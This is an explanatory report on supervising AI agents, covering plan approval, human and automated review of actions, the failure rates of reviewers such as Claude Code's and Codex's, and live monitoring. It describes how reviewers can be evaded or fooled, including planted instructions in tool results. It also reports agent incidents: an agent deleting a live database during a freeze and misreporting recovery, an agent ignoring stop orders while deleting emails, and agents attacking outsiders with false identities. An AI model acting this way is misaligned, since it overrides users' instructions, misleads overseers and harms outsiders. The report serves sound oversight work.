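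Cocoa, a document editor for scientific researchers, also lets the user divide up the work by assigning each step of a plan to the agent or to themselves (Feng, Pu and colleagues, *Cocoa*, 2024). The agent pauses when it reaches one of the user's steps, and the user can revise later steps after seeing early results. In a lab study, 16 researchers found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat interface with the same agent, and no harder to use.

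Rereading a whole plan after each revision is tedious, so some tools show only the differences. *Plan Diff* (backnotprop, 2026) describes how Plannotator marks the lines a coding agent has added and removed since an earlier version. In Shux, a tool from Coder, the person can edit the plan in a separate program, and Shux then sends the agent a list of the changes. Several small changes can add up to a large one, so comparing each draft with the last version the person approved is safer than comparing it only with the previous draft.

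### Why people reject more plans than actions

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. One likely reason is that a user may see one plan in a task and then dozens of permission requests, so the plan gets more attention. A plan also shows the agent's intent. A request to refund $40 on order 2217 looks the same whether or not the agent has understood the returns policy, but a plan to "refund all late parcels in full" reveals the misunderstanding.

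The gap probably exaggerates how much more carefully people read plans. Most individual commands are harmless, so users are right to approve nearly all of them. Rejecting a plan can mean just asking for another draft, and it wastes little work because the agent has not started. Many changes to plans are also matters of taste. When Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, participants often edited plans to add their own preferences. The 39% therefore doesn't show how many of the rejected plans were faulty, or how many faulty ones users accepted.

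The acceptance rate is a poor target for the same reason. Yocco suggests aiming for more than 85% of plans accepted without edits, but a shop could reach that figure with a clerk who accepts every plan without reading it. A more useful measure, also from Yocco, is whether the person can list the plan's steps ten seconds after it is hidden.

### How a plausible plan misleads

Taking part in planning does not necessarily help people judge a plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. The study separately varied whether participants could edit the agent's plan and whether they could correct its actions as it worked. Three of the six original plans were sound and three were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome, and the study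 counted their trust as appropriate if they trusted a top-quality plan or distrusted a worse one.

Trust was appropriate about 50% of the time in all four groups. A person who trusted every original plan would have scored the same. On the three tasks that began with flawed plans, between 3% and 27% of participants judged the plan correctly, depending on the task and group. Being able to edit plans made no consistent difference, although 104 of the 121 people who could do so changed at least one.

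Editing also made good plans worse, lowering their average quality from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Editing did help with a currency exchange in which the agent had put two transactions into one step but could carry out only one. Nobody got the right result without editing the plan, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it succeeded.

Even with a top-quality plan, 235 of 717 runs ended in the wrong result. In about half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong. For example, the refund agent might correctly plan to refund a broken item but then use the wrong order number. Correcting the agent's actions along the way could help with such errors. On a travel task where the agent tended to pick an unsuitable itinerary, these corrections raised the success rate from 6% or less to at least 22%.

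The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and current agents would make far fewer of these errors. The participants were also paid online workers with little of their own at stake. But their misplaced trust is harder to attribute to the old model, since a better model can write an even more convincing plan.

Experienced users take a similar shortcut. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, and at least five relied on the plan when reviewing finished work, as if the agent had followed it faithfully. One looked at the plan and the outcome and did not care what happened in between. The researchers see this as a practical response to having more material than anyone can read. They did not measure how often it led to mistakes. Twelve of the developers worked at one company, and most gave their agents small tasks, which leave less room for the work to depart from the plan.

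Of 12 Magentic-UI users, four said it followed plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it had not taken up their changes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) treats the developers' shortcut as a sign that supervising agents wears down the judgment that supervision requires. Passi also worked on the interview study, so this is a broader interpretation of the same evidence.

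Plan review is therefore a good time to correct the goal, but an approved plan is weak evidence that the work will be right. The shop's manager could test the plan by deciding ten complaints by hand and comparing those decisions with the ones the agent would make. In a similar check suggested by He et al., the agent first runs the whole task in simulation, and the person then decides whether to intervene.

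The shop can also enforce the plan through the payment tool. If the plan lists the order number, item and amount for each of the 140 refunds, the tool can refuse any refund not on the list. The manager then doesn't have to assume that the agent will follow the plan, though someone still has to check that the list is right.

### When a changed plan needs fresh consent

Plans often have to change once work begins. Magentic-UI regularly checks whether the plan still fits and, if not, drafts a new one for the user to approve. Three of the 12 participants found this excessive when they had asked for the change themselves. Three also wanted changes to the plan to be easier to see.

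Consent should cover only what the person could see when they gave it. The agent should ask again if a change adds a new kind of action, sends money or data somewhere new, affects more people, costs more, removes a check, or makes the result harder to reverse. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, where far more people could have read it. If a customer's card has expired, a refund agent should likewise ask before paying by bank transfer. It can answer complaints in a different order without asking.

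When a person edits the plan and nothing else changes, the agent doesn't need to ask them to approve the edit. But in Cocoa, a major edit to one step can lead the software to replace the steps after it. A manager who changes "refund" to "replace" for broken kettles might find that the agent now also plans to order more kettles from the supplier. The software should point out the new steps and ask the manager to approve only those.

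The saved plan also has to stay accurate. Anthropic advises updating it whenever the work departs from it, so that a later reviewer compares the result with the right version. But if the agent updates the plan itself, the plan will match the work even though nobody agreed to the change. The supervisor may also need to reopen a plan that the agent is following correctly, since *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people's idea of a correct result often changed while the agent worked.

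### Grouping questions into one interruption

Some people want an agent to ask questions, but not one at a time. Five of the 12 Magentic-UI participants wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague, and two preferred to get several at once. In the *Hedwig* (2026) survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two preferred them only when something risky or unexpected happened. These are small groups, but their preferences suit work like the backlog, where the agent can set one complaint aside and continue with the next.

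While planning, the agent should ask every question it can foresee. Once work starts, it can collect new questions, merge those that are really the same, and present them at an agreed time. Suppose 40 complaints raise three distinct questions, one of which is whether the 30-day refund period starts at dispatch or delivery. At $2 per interruption, asking about each complaint separately would cost $80, while a single ten-minute session with a clerk paid $30 an hour would cost $5.

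With each question, the agent should give the likely answers, one or two real examples, and the number of complaints and amount of money that depend on the answer. These details matter more when questions are grouped, because a wrong answer about the 30-day period could affect 25 customers instead of one. The agent should interrupt at once, rather than wait for the next session, if the rest of the work depends on the answer or if a delay would do harm, as when a parcel is about to leave for the wrong address.

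## Approving actions during the run, by a person or by an automated reviewer

Some of an agent's actions still need approval after the supervisor has approved its plan. A person can answer each approval prompt, or an automated reviewer can decide instead. Coding agents are moving toward automated review. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 12, 2026 the automated reviewer was on by default in interactive Claude Code sessions on every subscription plan.

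### Why people stop reading prompts

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval prompts. For example, a clerk who has approved 80 refunds today may click on the next one without reading it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and sending fewer prompts won't fix it. A clerk might read the first prompt of the morning, notice that it lists a coffee machine beside a complaint about a kettle, and approve the refund anyway because they assume the agent has information they don't.

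Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic put the share at 93% when it described how it built its reviewer, and at 97% in August 2026. These rates do not prove that people are careless, since most commands are harmless. To find out whether people read the prompts, someone has to show them a bad action and see whether they approve it.

### What 1,053 testers missed

Anthropic ran such a test through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the organizers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran.

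The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused six that the reviewer had allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
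| **Reviewer allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the person and the automated reviewer caught 943 commands (89.6%), only 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer alone. If people had caught the reviewer's misses at the same rate as other commands, they would have found about 16 of the 116. They found six, so the commands the reviewer missed were probably harder for people to recognize too. For the same reason, a manager who multiplies the two miss rates to estimate how many commands would get past both checks will overestimate the benefit of adding the second.

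People also refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Under the shop's cost rule, with a $2 prompt and 1% of refunds wrong, a clerk who catches 17% of errors is worth asking about refunds above roughly $1,180. For a clerk who catches 5%, the threshold rises to $4,000. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, though, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

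The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Developers might read more carefully when their own code is at risk. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic also sells the product, and its account doesn't include a false alarm rate for this experiment. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Even so, these limitations are unlikely to explain all of a 75-percentage-point gap. The 13.6% figure is less reliable for predicting how well a particular clerk would do with refunds.

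Anthropic also compared automated review with manual approval in real use. In the flagged sessions it examined in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer and 6.3% of those with manual approval. A model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The rate was lower with the automated reviewer at every level of severity. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. The rates also depend on which sessions get flagged. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions under automated review, the rate of harm in those sessions will be lower even if the reviewer prevents none.

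### Independent studies of approval prompts

People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the person had asked for, such as adding $12 of travel insurance or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of these overreaching actions and refused about 6% of the actions that the task required.

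That is more than four times the detection rate in Anthropic's test, and differences between the two studies may explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language. There were only 18 of them, and more than a third concerned something the person hadn't asked for, so participants had frequent reason to stay alert. Some of the overreach was harmless. For example, 88% of these participants allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. Without that call, the share of overreaching actions they approved falls to 32%. Participants spent about eight seconds on each decision, and nothing real was at stake for them.

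Another 44 participants worked with an automated reviewer that allowed eight actions by itself and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. The participants approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions. So even when a reviewer refers every overreaching action to a person, the person may still approve many of them.

Yan's remaining 35 participants wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving most decisions for later, and then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. People who have written their own rules may feel they have already dealt with the risk. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

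*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how 107 software practitioners answered questions about permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so actual habits are probably worse. But more than three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Actions that look routine therefore get the least attention, even if their effects are serious.

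People who carefully check an agent's output don't always check its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still did so.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A warning about past accidents is therefore unlikely to make the shop's clerk read more closely. Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to code were less likely to skip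 close review when approving four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

Poor prompts also appear in accounts of actual damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and judged that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had approved everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive person could have approved it.

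### How an automated reviewer decides

Claude Code's reviewer is the best documented. Anthropic describes the following steps:

1. **Allowed tools.** Actions that only read or search go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and revert later. Any narrow permission rules the user has written also apply.
2. **A fast filter.** For everything else, including shell commands and web requests, a model gives a one-word answer on whether to block. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it doesn't object, the action runs.
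3. **A second look.** If the filter objects, the model examines the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.
4. **Refusal with a reason.** The agent learns why the reviewer blocked the action. It also receives an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block.
5. **Return to a person.** After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running with nobody present, the run ends.

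The fourth step saves the most interruptions, because an agent that is blocked by mistake can usually try again without involving the user. The fifth limits how long an agent can keep trying to do something the reviewer won't allow.

The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, such as the contents of a web page, because attackers can plant instructions in them. A separate scanner reads those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. When Anthropic also gave the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer missed more overeager actions. A version that saw only tool calls missed the fewest, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

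With so little information, the reviewer may not be able to tell what an action affects. If an agent tries to cancel job 4812, the reviewer may see the job number but not the search result that shows whose job it is. Anthropic has since used software to give the reviewer some facts, such as whether code is being sent somewhere public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

A shop that copied this design wouldn't catch the coffee machine refund. The customer's complaint reaches the agent through a tool and comes from a stranger, so the reviewer wouldn't see it. The reviewer would see only the manager's instructions and a $400 refund on a valid order. The shop could add a menu to its returns form for customers to choose the damaged item, and have ordinary software send the reviewer that choice along with the item on the order. The reviewer could then spot the mismatch without reading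 anything the customer wrote.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

The reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. Most of the 52 were actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterward. With so few cases, the true miss rate for actions like these could be from about 9% to 30%.

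Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. At these rates, the reviewer blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions, catches eight of the harmful ones and misses two. The fast filter alone has a false alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%, which gives a very different result:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
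| Fast filter alone | 849 | 9 | 1 |
| Filter and second look | 40 | 8 | 2 |

The second look removes about 800 false alarms and lets through roughly one more harmful action. Five of every six blocks are still mistakes. That error rate would be unacceptable if each block interrupted a person, but it is acceptable when the agent tries another way. False alarms also add up over a long session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions and have to return to manual approval.

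The miss rate depends heavily on the kind of action. It was 11% for the dangerous commands in the August experiment and 5.7% for 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the reviewer with examples designed to defeat it, and its miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. None of these figures covers refunds, so a shop would have to measure its own reviewer on past cases.

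In most of the overeager actions that Anthropic found had been wrongly approved, the reviewer recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) independently tested three products for this weakness, using 128 tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of projects but doesn't say that it may delete only the user's own files.

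The reviewers did badly. Claude Code's approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted actions, and none was clearly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one. Stronger models didn't consistently help. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, the number of forbidden actions approved fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the model refused to answer whenever the software prompted it for a second look, and the software treats a refusal as a block. The number of harmless actions blocked rose from 23 of 224 to 134.

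These rates say little about ordinary work, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that neither the user nor any tool result had mentioned. No reviewer can enforce a limit that nobody has told it about. The researchers therefore added a sentence to each request stating which items the agent could change, and asked the reviewers to judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Misses before | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
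|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The "before" figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because the reviewers don't always give the same answer twice. The clearer requests helped the agents even more than they helped the reviewers. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Yang and colleagues wrote those sentences from the answer key, so they were more complete than a busy manager's instructions usually are. Even so, a manager would probably prevent more mistakes by writing "refund only the item named in the complaint" than by buying a better reviewer.

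Once the scope was clear, showing tool results to the reviewer also reduced misses, from 9% to 2% across the models tested. Without a clear scope, showing them made no improvement overall. The test didn't include attackers who plant text in tool results, and the risk of such attacks is Anthropic's main reason for hiding the results from the reviewer.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox and asks for approval only when it needs to do something outside it, such as reach a website or edit a file in another folder. Auto-review sends those requests to a second agent instead of a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, this changes who decides without widening what the sandbox allows.

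Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect of automated review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

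| | Claude Code's reviewer | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading, searching and editing the project | Requests that the sandbox or a permission setting would hold for approval |
| What it reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and tool results |
| When it gives up | Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews within a turn |
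| Harmless actions it blocks | 0.4% of all tool calls | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Overeager actions it misses | 17% of 52 real ones | 9.7% of artificial ones |

The last two rows don't show which reviewer is better. Codex's 0.9% applies only to the small share of actions that leave the sandbox, and artificial test cases can be easier to recognize than real ones. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the reviewers also judged different sets of actions, each from its own agent, with 24 forbidden actions for Claude Code and 84 for Codex.

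A comparison that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs has a similar problem. With the reviewer on, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against three Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But without a reviewer, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the difference came from the models rather than the reviewers. Auto-review prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

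OpenAI's way of handling disagreements between the user and the reviewer is worth copying. If the reviewer refuses an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer sees the approval but may still refuse. This is much narrower than "don't ask again." In the shop, a manager could approve one $400 refund without approving the next.

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorization. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer guarantees nothing. It never sees harm done inside the sandbox, and a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless. The shop would miss harm in the same way if its reviewer saw only refunds above $50, because an agent could send hundreds of wrong $40 refunds without triggering a review.

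### Actions that still need a careful person

Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It said in its earlier account that someone who reviews every action carefully might be worse off with the automated reviewer. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured how people usually respond to prompts, not how well they can judge an action when they try.

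A careful person is most useful when a mistake would be serious and the person has information the automated reviewer lacks. A clerk may remember promising a customer an exception on the phone. The manager knows whether "clear the backlog" was meant to include complaints from wholesale buyers, which no reviewer can work out from the instruction. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous.

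For the shop, this suggests asking a person about large refunds, first payments to new suppliers, offers sent to many customers at once, and cases where the policy is unclear. The automated reviewer should check these actions first and refuse clear violations outright, so that the person doesn't have to review requests it would block anyway. Yan's participants approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that a reviewer passed to them, so a one-click option to release a blocked refund would undo much of the protection.

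The number of prompts matters too. If 3% of the shop's 1,000 daily cases need a person, there will be 30 prompts a day. If 20% do, there will be 200, and a clerk working alone would pass the 50-prompt mark before lunch.

### Making the prompt worth reading

Many prompts show only the command that the agent wants to run. For the mistaken refund, that might be "Refund order 2217, $400.00. Allow?" A clerk would have to open the complaint to see anything wrong. A better prompt puts the relevant facts together:

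> **Refund $400 for a coffee machine?**
>
> The customer reported: a cracked kettle, $40
>
> The agent wants to refund: a coffee machine, $400, order 2217
>
> Why you are seeing this: the amount is above $50, and the items don't match
>
> If this is wrong: the shop can get the money back only if the customer returns it

The shop's software should fill in these facts from the order and the returns form. If the agent writes the summary, it may repeat its own misunderstanding of the refund, and the reviewer won't see that it conflicts with those records.

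Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured how much seeing a command's effects helps a reviewer, using an AI reviewer rather than a person. Their system runs each command in a sandbox and reports the changes to the reviewer, which decides whether to keep or reverse them. They tested it on tasks where an ordinary-looking command started a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. 7.8% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% with six existing systems. On a broader set of tasks, the rate was 6.7%, compared with at least 14.8%.

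False alarms fell even more sharply. The researchers paired each dangerous task with a harmless one that used the same command. The reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions without the report and 1.0% with it. Asking the model to predict the effects reduced harm but left false alarms at 61.8%, so reducing them required showing it what actually happened. The researchers built the first set of tasks themselves, and the method can't reverse anything that leaves the sandbox, such as a refund, for which the nearest equivalent is a dry run.

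Better information helps only if the person thinks about it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. For large refunds, the shop's software could show the clerk the complaint and the customer's recent orders, ask which item to refund, and only then reveal the agent's choice. A clerk who picks the kettle would expose the error without having to suspect the agent. This takes longer than clicking "allow," so it suits 30 prompts a day but not 200. Mitchell and colleagues argue for this kind of deliberate friction at important points, but they haven't tested how many errors it would catch.

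Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the clerk clicks "no" to the coffee machine, that could mean "wrong item" or "don't compensate this customer." If "no" is the only option, the agent might try a $400 store credit next, even when the clerk meant the second. Salerno and colleagues also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

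The shop can check whether its prompts work by repeating Anthropic's experiment on a small scale. The software would occasionally show a clerk a made-up refund with an obvious mismatch and record the answer, without paying anyone. The clerks should know that such tests happen, but not when. If they approve most of the mismatches, the shop can't count their approval as a safeguard until it has reduced the number of prompts or redesigned them.

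## Watching a running agent and stepping in

Approval prompts and automated reviewers stop only the actions that a person or model recognizes as risky. The rest go ahead, so a person still has to notice when a run is going wrong and be able to intervene.

### What people do while an agent works

The main evidence on this comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study. The researchers could examine tool calls from thousands of customers on the company's public interface, but only one call at a time. In Claude Code, they could follow whole sessions. They used Claude to classify the data because privacy rules prevented them from inspecting it themselves.

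Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions in advance than new users but interrupt more often, which Anthropic interprets as a shift to monitoring. However, Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may just have been changing a setting they never liked. The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of vigilance, because it can fall when the agent improves and doesn't include the mistakes people missed. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

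A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes over about three months, ending in early January 2026, and then became somewhat shorter. On the public interface, people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, though both figures are probably too high.

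The study covers one company's models, and the Claude Code sessions were overwhelmingly for programming. Far more sessions probably run without manual approval now, because Claude Code has since made automated review the default.

Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. The most common reasons suggest different remedies:

| Who stopped the work | Reason | Share | What it suggests |
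|---|---|---|---|
| User | To add missing technical context or make a correction | 32% | A fuller instruction might have prevented some of these |
| User | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | People need to see progress and cost |
| User | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% | Many interruptions have nothing to do with failure |
| User | They wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing | 7% | The plan could assign that step to a person |
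| User | The requirements had changed | 5% | The plan needs updating and perhaps fresh consent |
| Agent | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Some choices could be settled during planning |
| Agent | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Read-only access might let the agent find these itself |
| Agent | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The instruction left something out |
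| Agent | To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The permissions don't fit the task, or the agent wants too much |
| Agent | To get approval before acting | 11% | The agent recognizes some consequential actions |

The listed reasons cover 68% of the interruptions, and none of them is to stop the agent from doing something dangerous. Such cases may be counted among the corrections, or they may be too rare to be listed. Either way, people mostly interrupt to steer ordinary work, so we can't learn much from these interruptions about how well people would catch a harmful action.

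On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. These questions are useful, but an agent only asks about what it recognizes as uncertain, so the refund agent that picked the wrong order didn't ask.

### Why watching is hard

People who watch agents often can't follow what they see. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company described their most recent waits for an agent. Ten said they often watched for errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped a run after noticing that the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the record of the agent's steps too hard to read. One regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it. Eleven switched to other work while they waited,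 and seven turned to their phones or social media.

Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a second assistant that reads the run and lists decisions the agent has made without asking. It can't act on the work. In a test, the 16 participants spent less time away from the task and noticed gaps in their own instructions, though they also reported more mental effort. These results concern attention and involvement, so they don't show that people would catch more harmful actions.

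A clerk in the shop who tried to read every step of 1,000 cases a day would soon give up. A screen showing the number of refunds, the total paid, the refused actions and any mismatched items would be easier to follow and could sound an alert when one of those figures looked wrong. Three incidents suggest what should trigger such an alert.

### A deleted database, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent several days in July 2025 building an app with an agent from the company Replit. Most of what is known comes from his own posts, reported in Fortune (2025) and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

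| When | What happened | What a person could have done |
|---|---|---|
| July 12 | Lemkin writes about using Replit | Give the agent a copy of the database instead of the live one |
| The following days | The agent repeatedly ignores code freezes, periods when it must not change anything | Remove its ability to make changes after the first violation |
| About July 17 | During a freeze, it deletes the live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | Nothing, unless the software had held the command for approval |
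| Afterward | It tells Lemkin that nobody can recover the data | Check Replit's documentation, or ask its staff |

The best chance to step in came before the agent deleted the database. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* quotes a post in which Lemkin complained of Replit "constantly ignoring code freezes" but was still excited to get back to work. The agent was producing pages that Lemkin liked, which made the violations easier to excuse. Yet each violation showed that the freeze was an instruction that nothing enforced.

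Believing the agent's answer about recovery could have made the loss permanent. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reversed database changes. Replit did recover the data, according to an article reposted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent had already fabricated reports and user data (SFist, 2025), so Lemkin had reason to check its answers elsewhere.

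### An agent that ignored orders to stop, February 2026

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tried an open-source agent called OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks, with good results. Yue then connected it to a larger, real inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until instructed.

The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue sent stop orders from a phone, but the agent carried on, and Yue had to run to the computer it was working on to shut it down. Yue posted an account on February 23. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction. In compaction, the software replaces a long conversation with a summary to make room for more, and the summary can leave out a rule.

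Every version of the story is based on Yue's posts, but the details vary. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, while the incident database records only that the agent attempted to delete them. Yue's explanation of the cause is plausible, but nobody else appears to have checked it.

Yue had two good chances to prevent the damage. Before connecting the real inbox, Yue could have given the agent permission to read emails but not delete them, a restriction that no summary could have removed. Once the deletions began, a message saying "stop" would work only if the agent read and followed it. Withdrawing the agent's access to the email account would have worked even if the agent ignored the message.

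### A security test that reached outsiders, July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. In ten of 122 runs, agents took actions against real people or organizations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took these actions in nine of its 43 runs.

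| When | What happened | What a person could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Before the runs | The testers allow open internet access and switch off the developers' filters against misuse. Some task descriptions wrongly imply that no permitted solution exists | Limit the agents to the sites they need, and check that the task is solvable |
| July 25–28 | One agent submits malicious code to a public software project and uses false identities to press for its approval. A volunteer or employee who maintains the project refuses it | Watch the runs live and stop the agent at its first contact with an outsider |
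| Morning of July 28 | AISI's security team notices data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the testers start reviewing the run within minutes | They acted promptly on the alert |
| Within an hour of the alert | AISI ends all the runs, isolates the machines and disables internal access to its most capable models | They stopped runs that had not yet shown a problem |

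AISI found no resulting harm in the real world. It cautions that the test conditions differed from those in public products and that it can't say how likely this behavior is elsewhere. AISI needed about an hour to stop the agents, but some of the activity may have gone unnoticed for as long as three days, and that difference matters most for a supervisor. Nobody had set up monitoring to follow the test as it ran, so the activity wasn't caught until general security monitoring picked it up.

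Reading the agent's reasoning might not have been enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models. A watcher should judge a run mainly by what the agent does, because the reasons it gives can make a harmful action look acceptable.

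### Signs that call for intervention

For the refund agent, seven signs deserve a response:

- **Action outside the stated scope:** The manager asked it to answer November's complaints, and it lowers the price of a kettle that several customers called too expensive.
- **A search for new credentials:** The payment service refuses a request, so the agent looks through the shop's shared files for another key. It should have asked for access.
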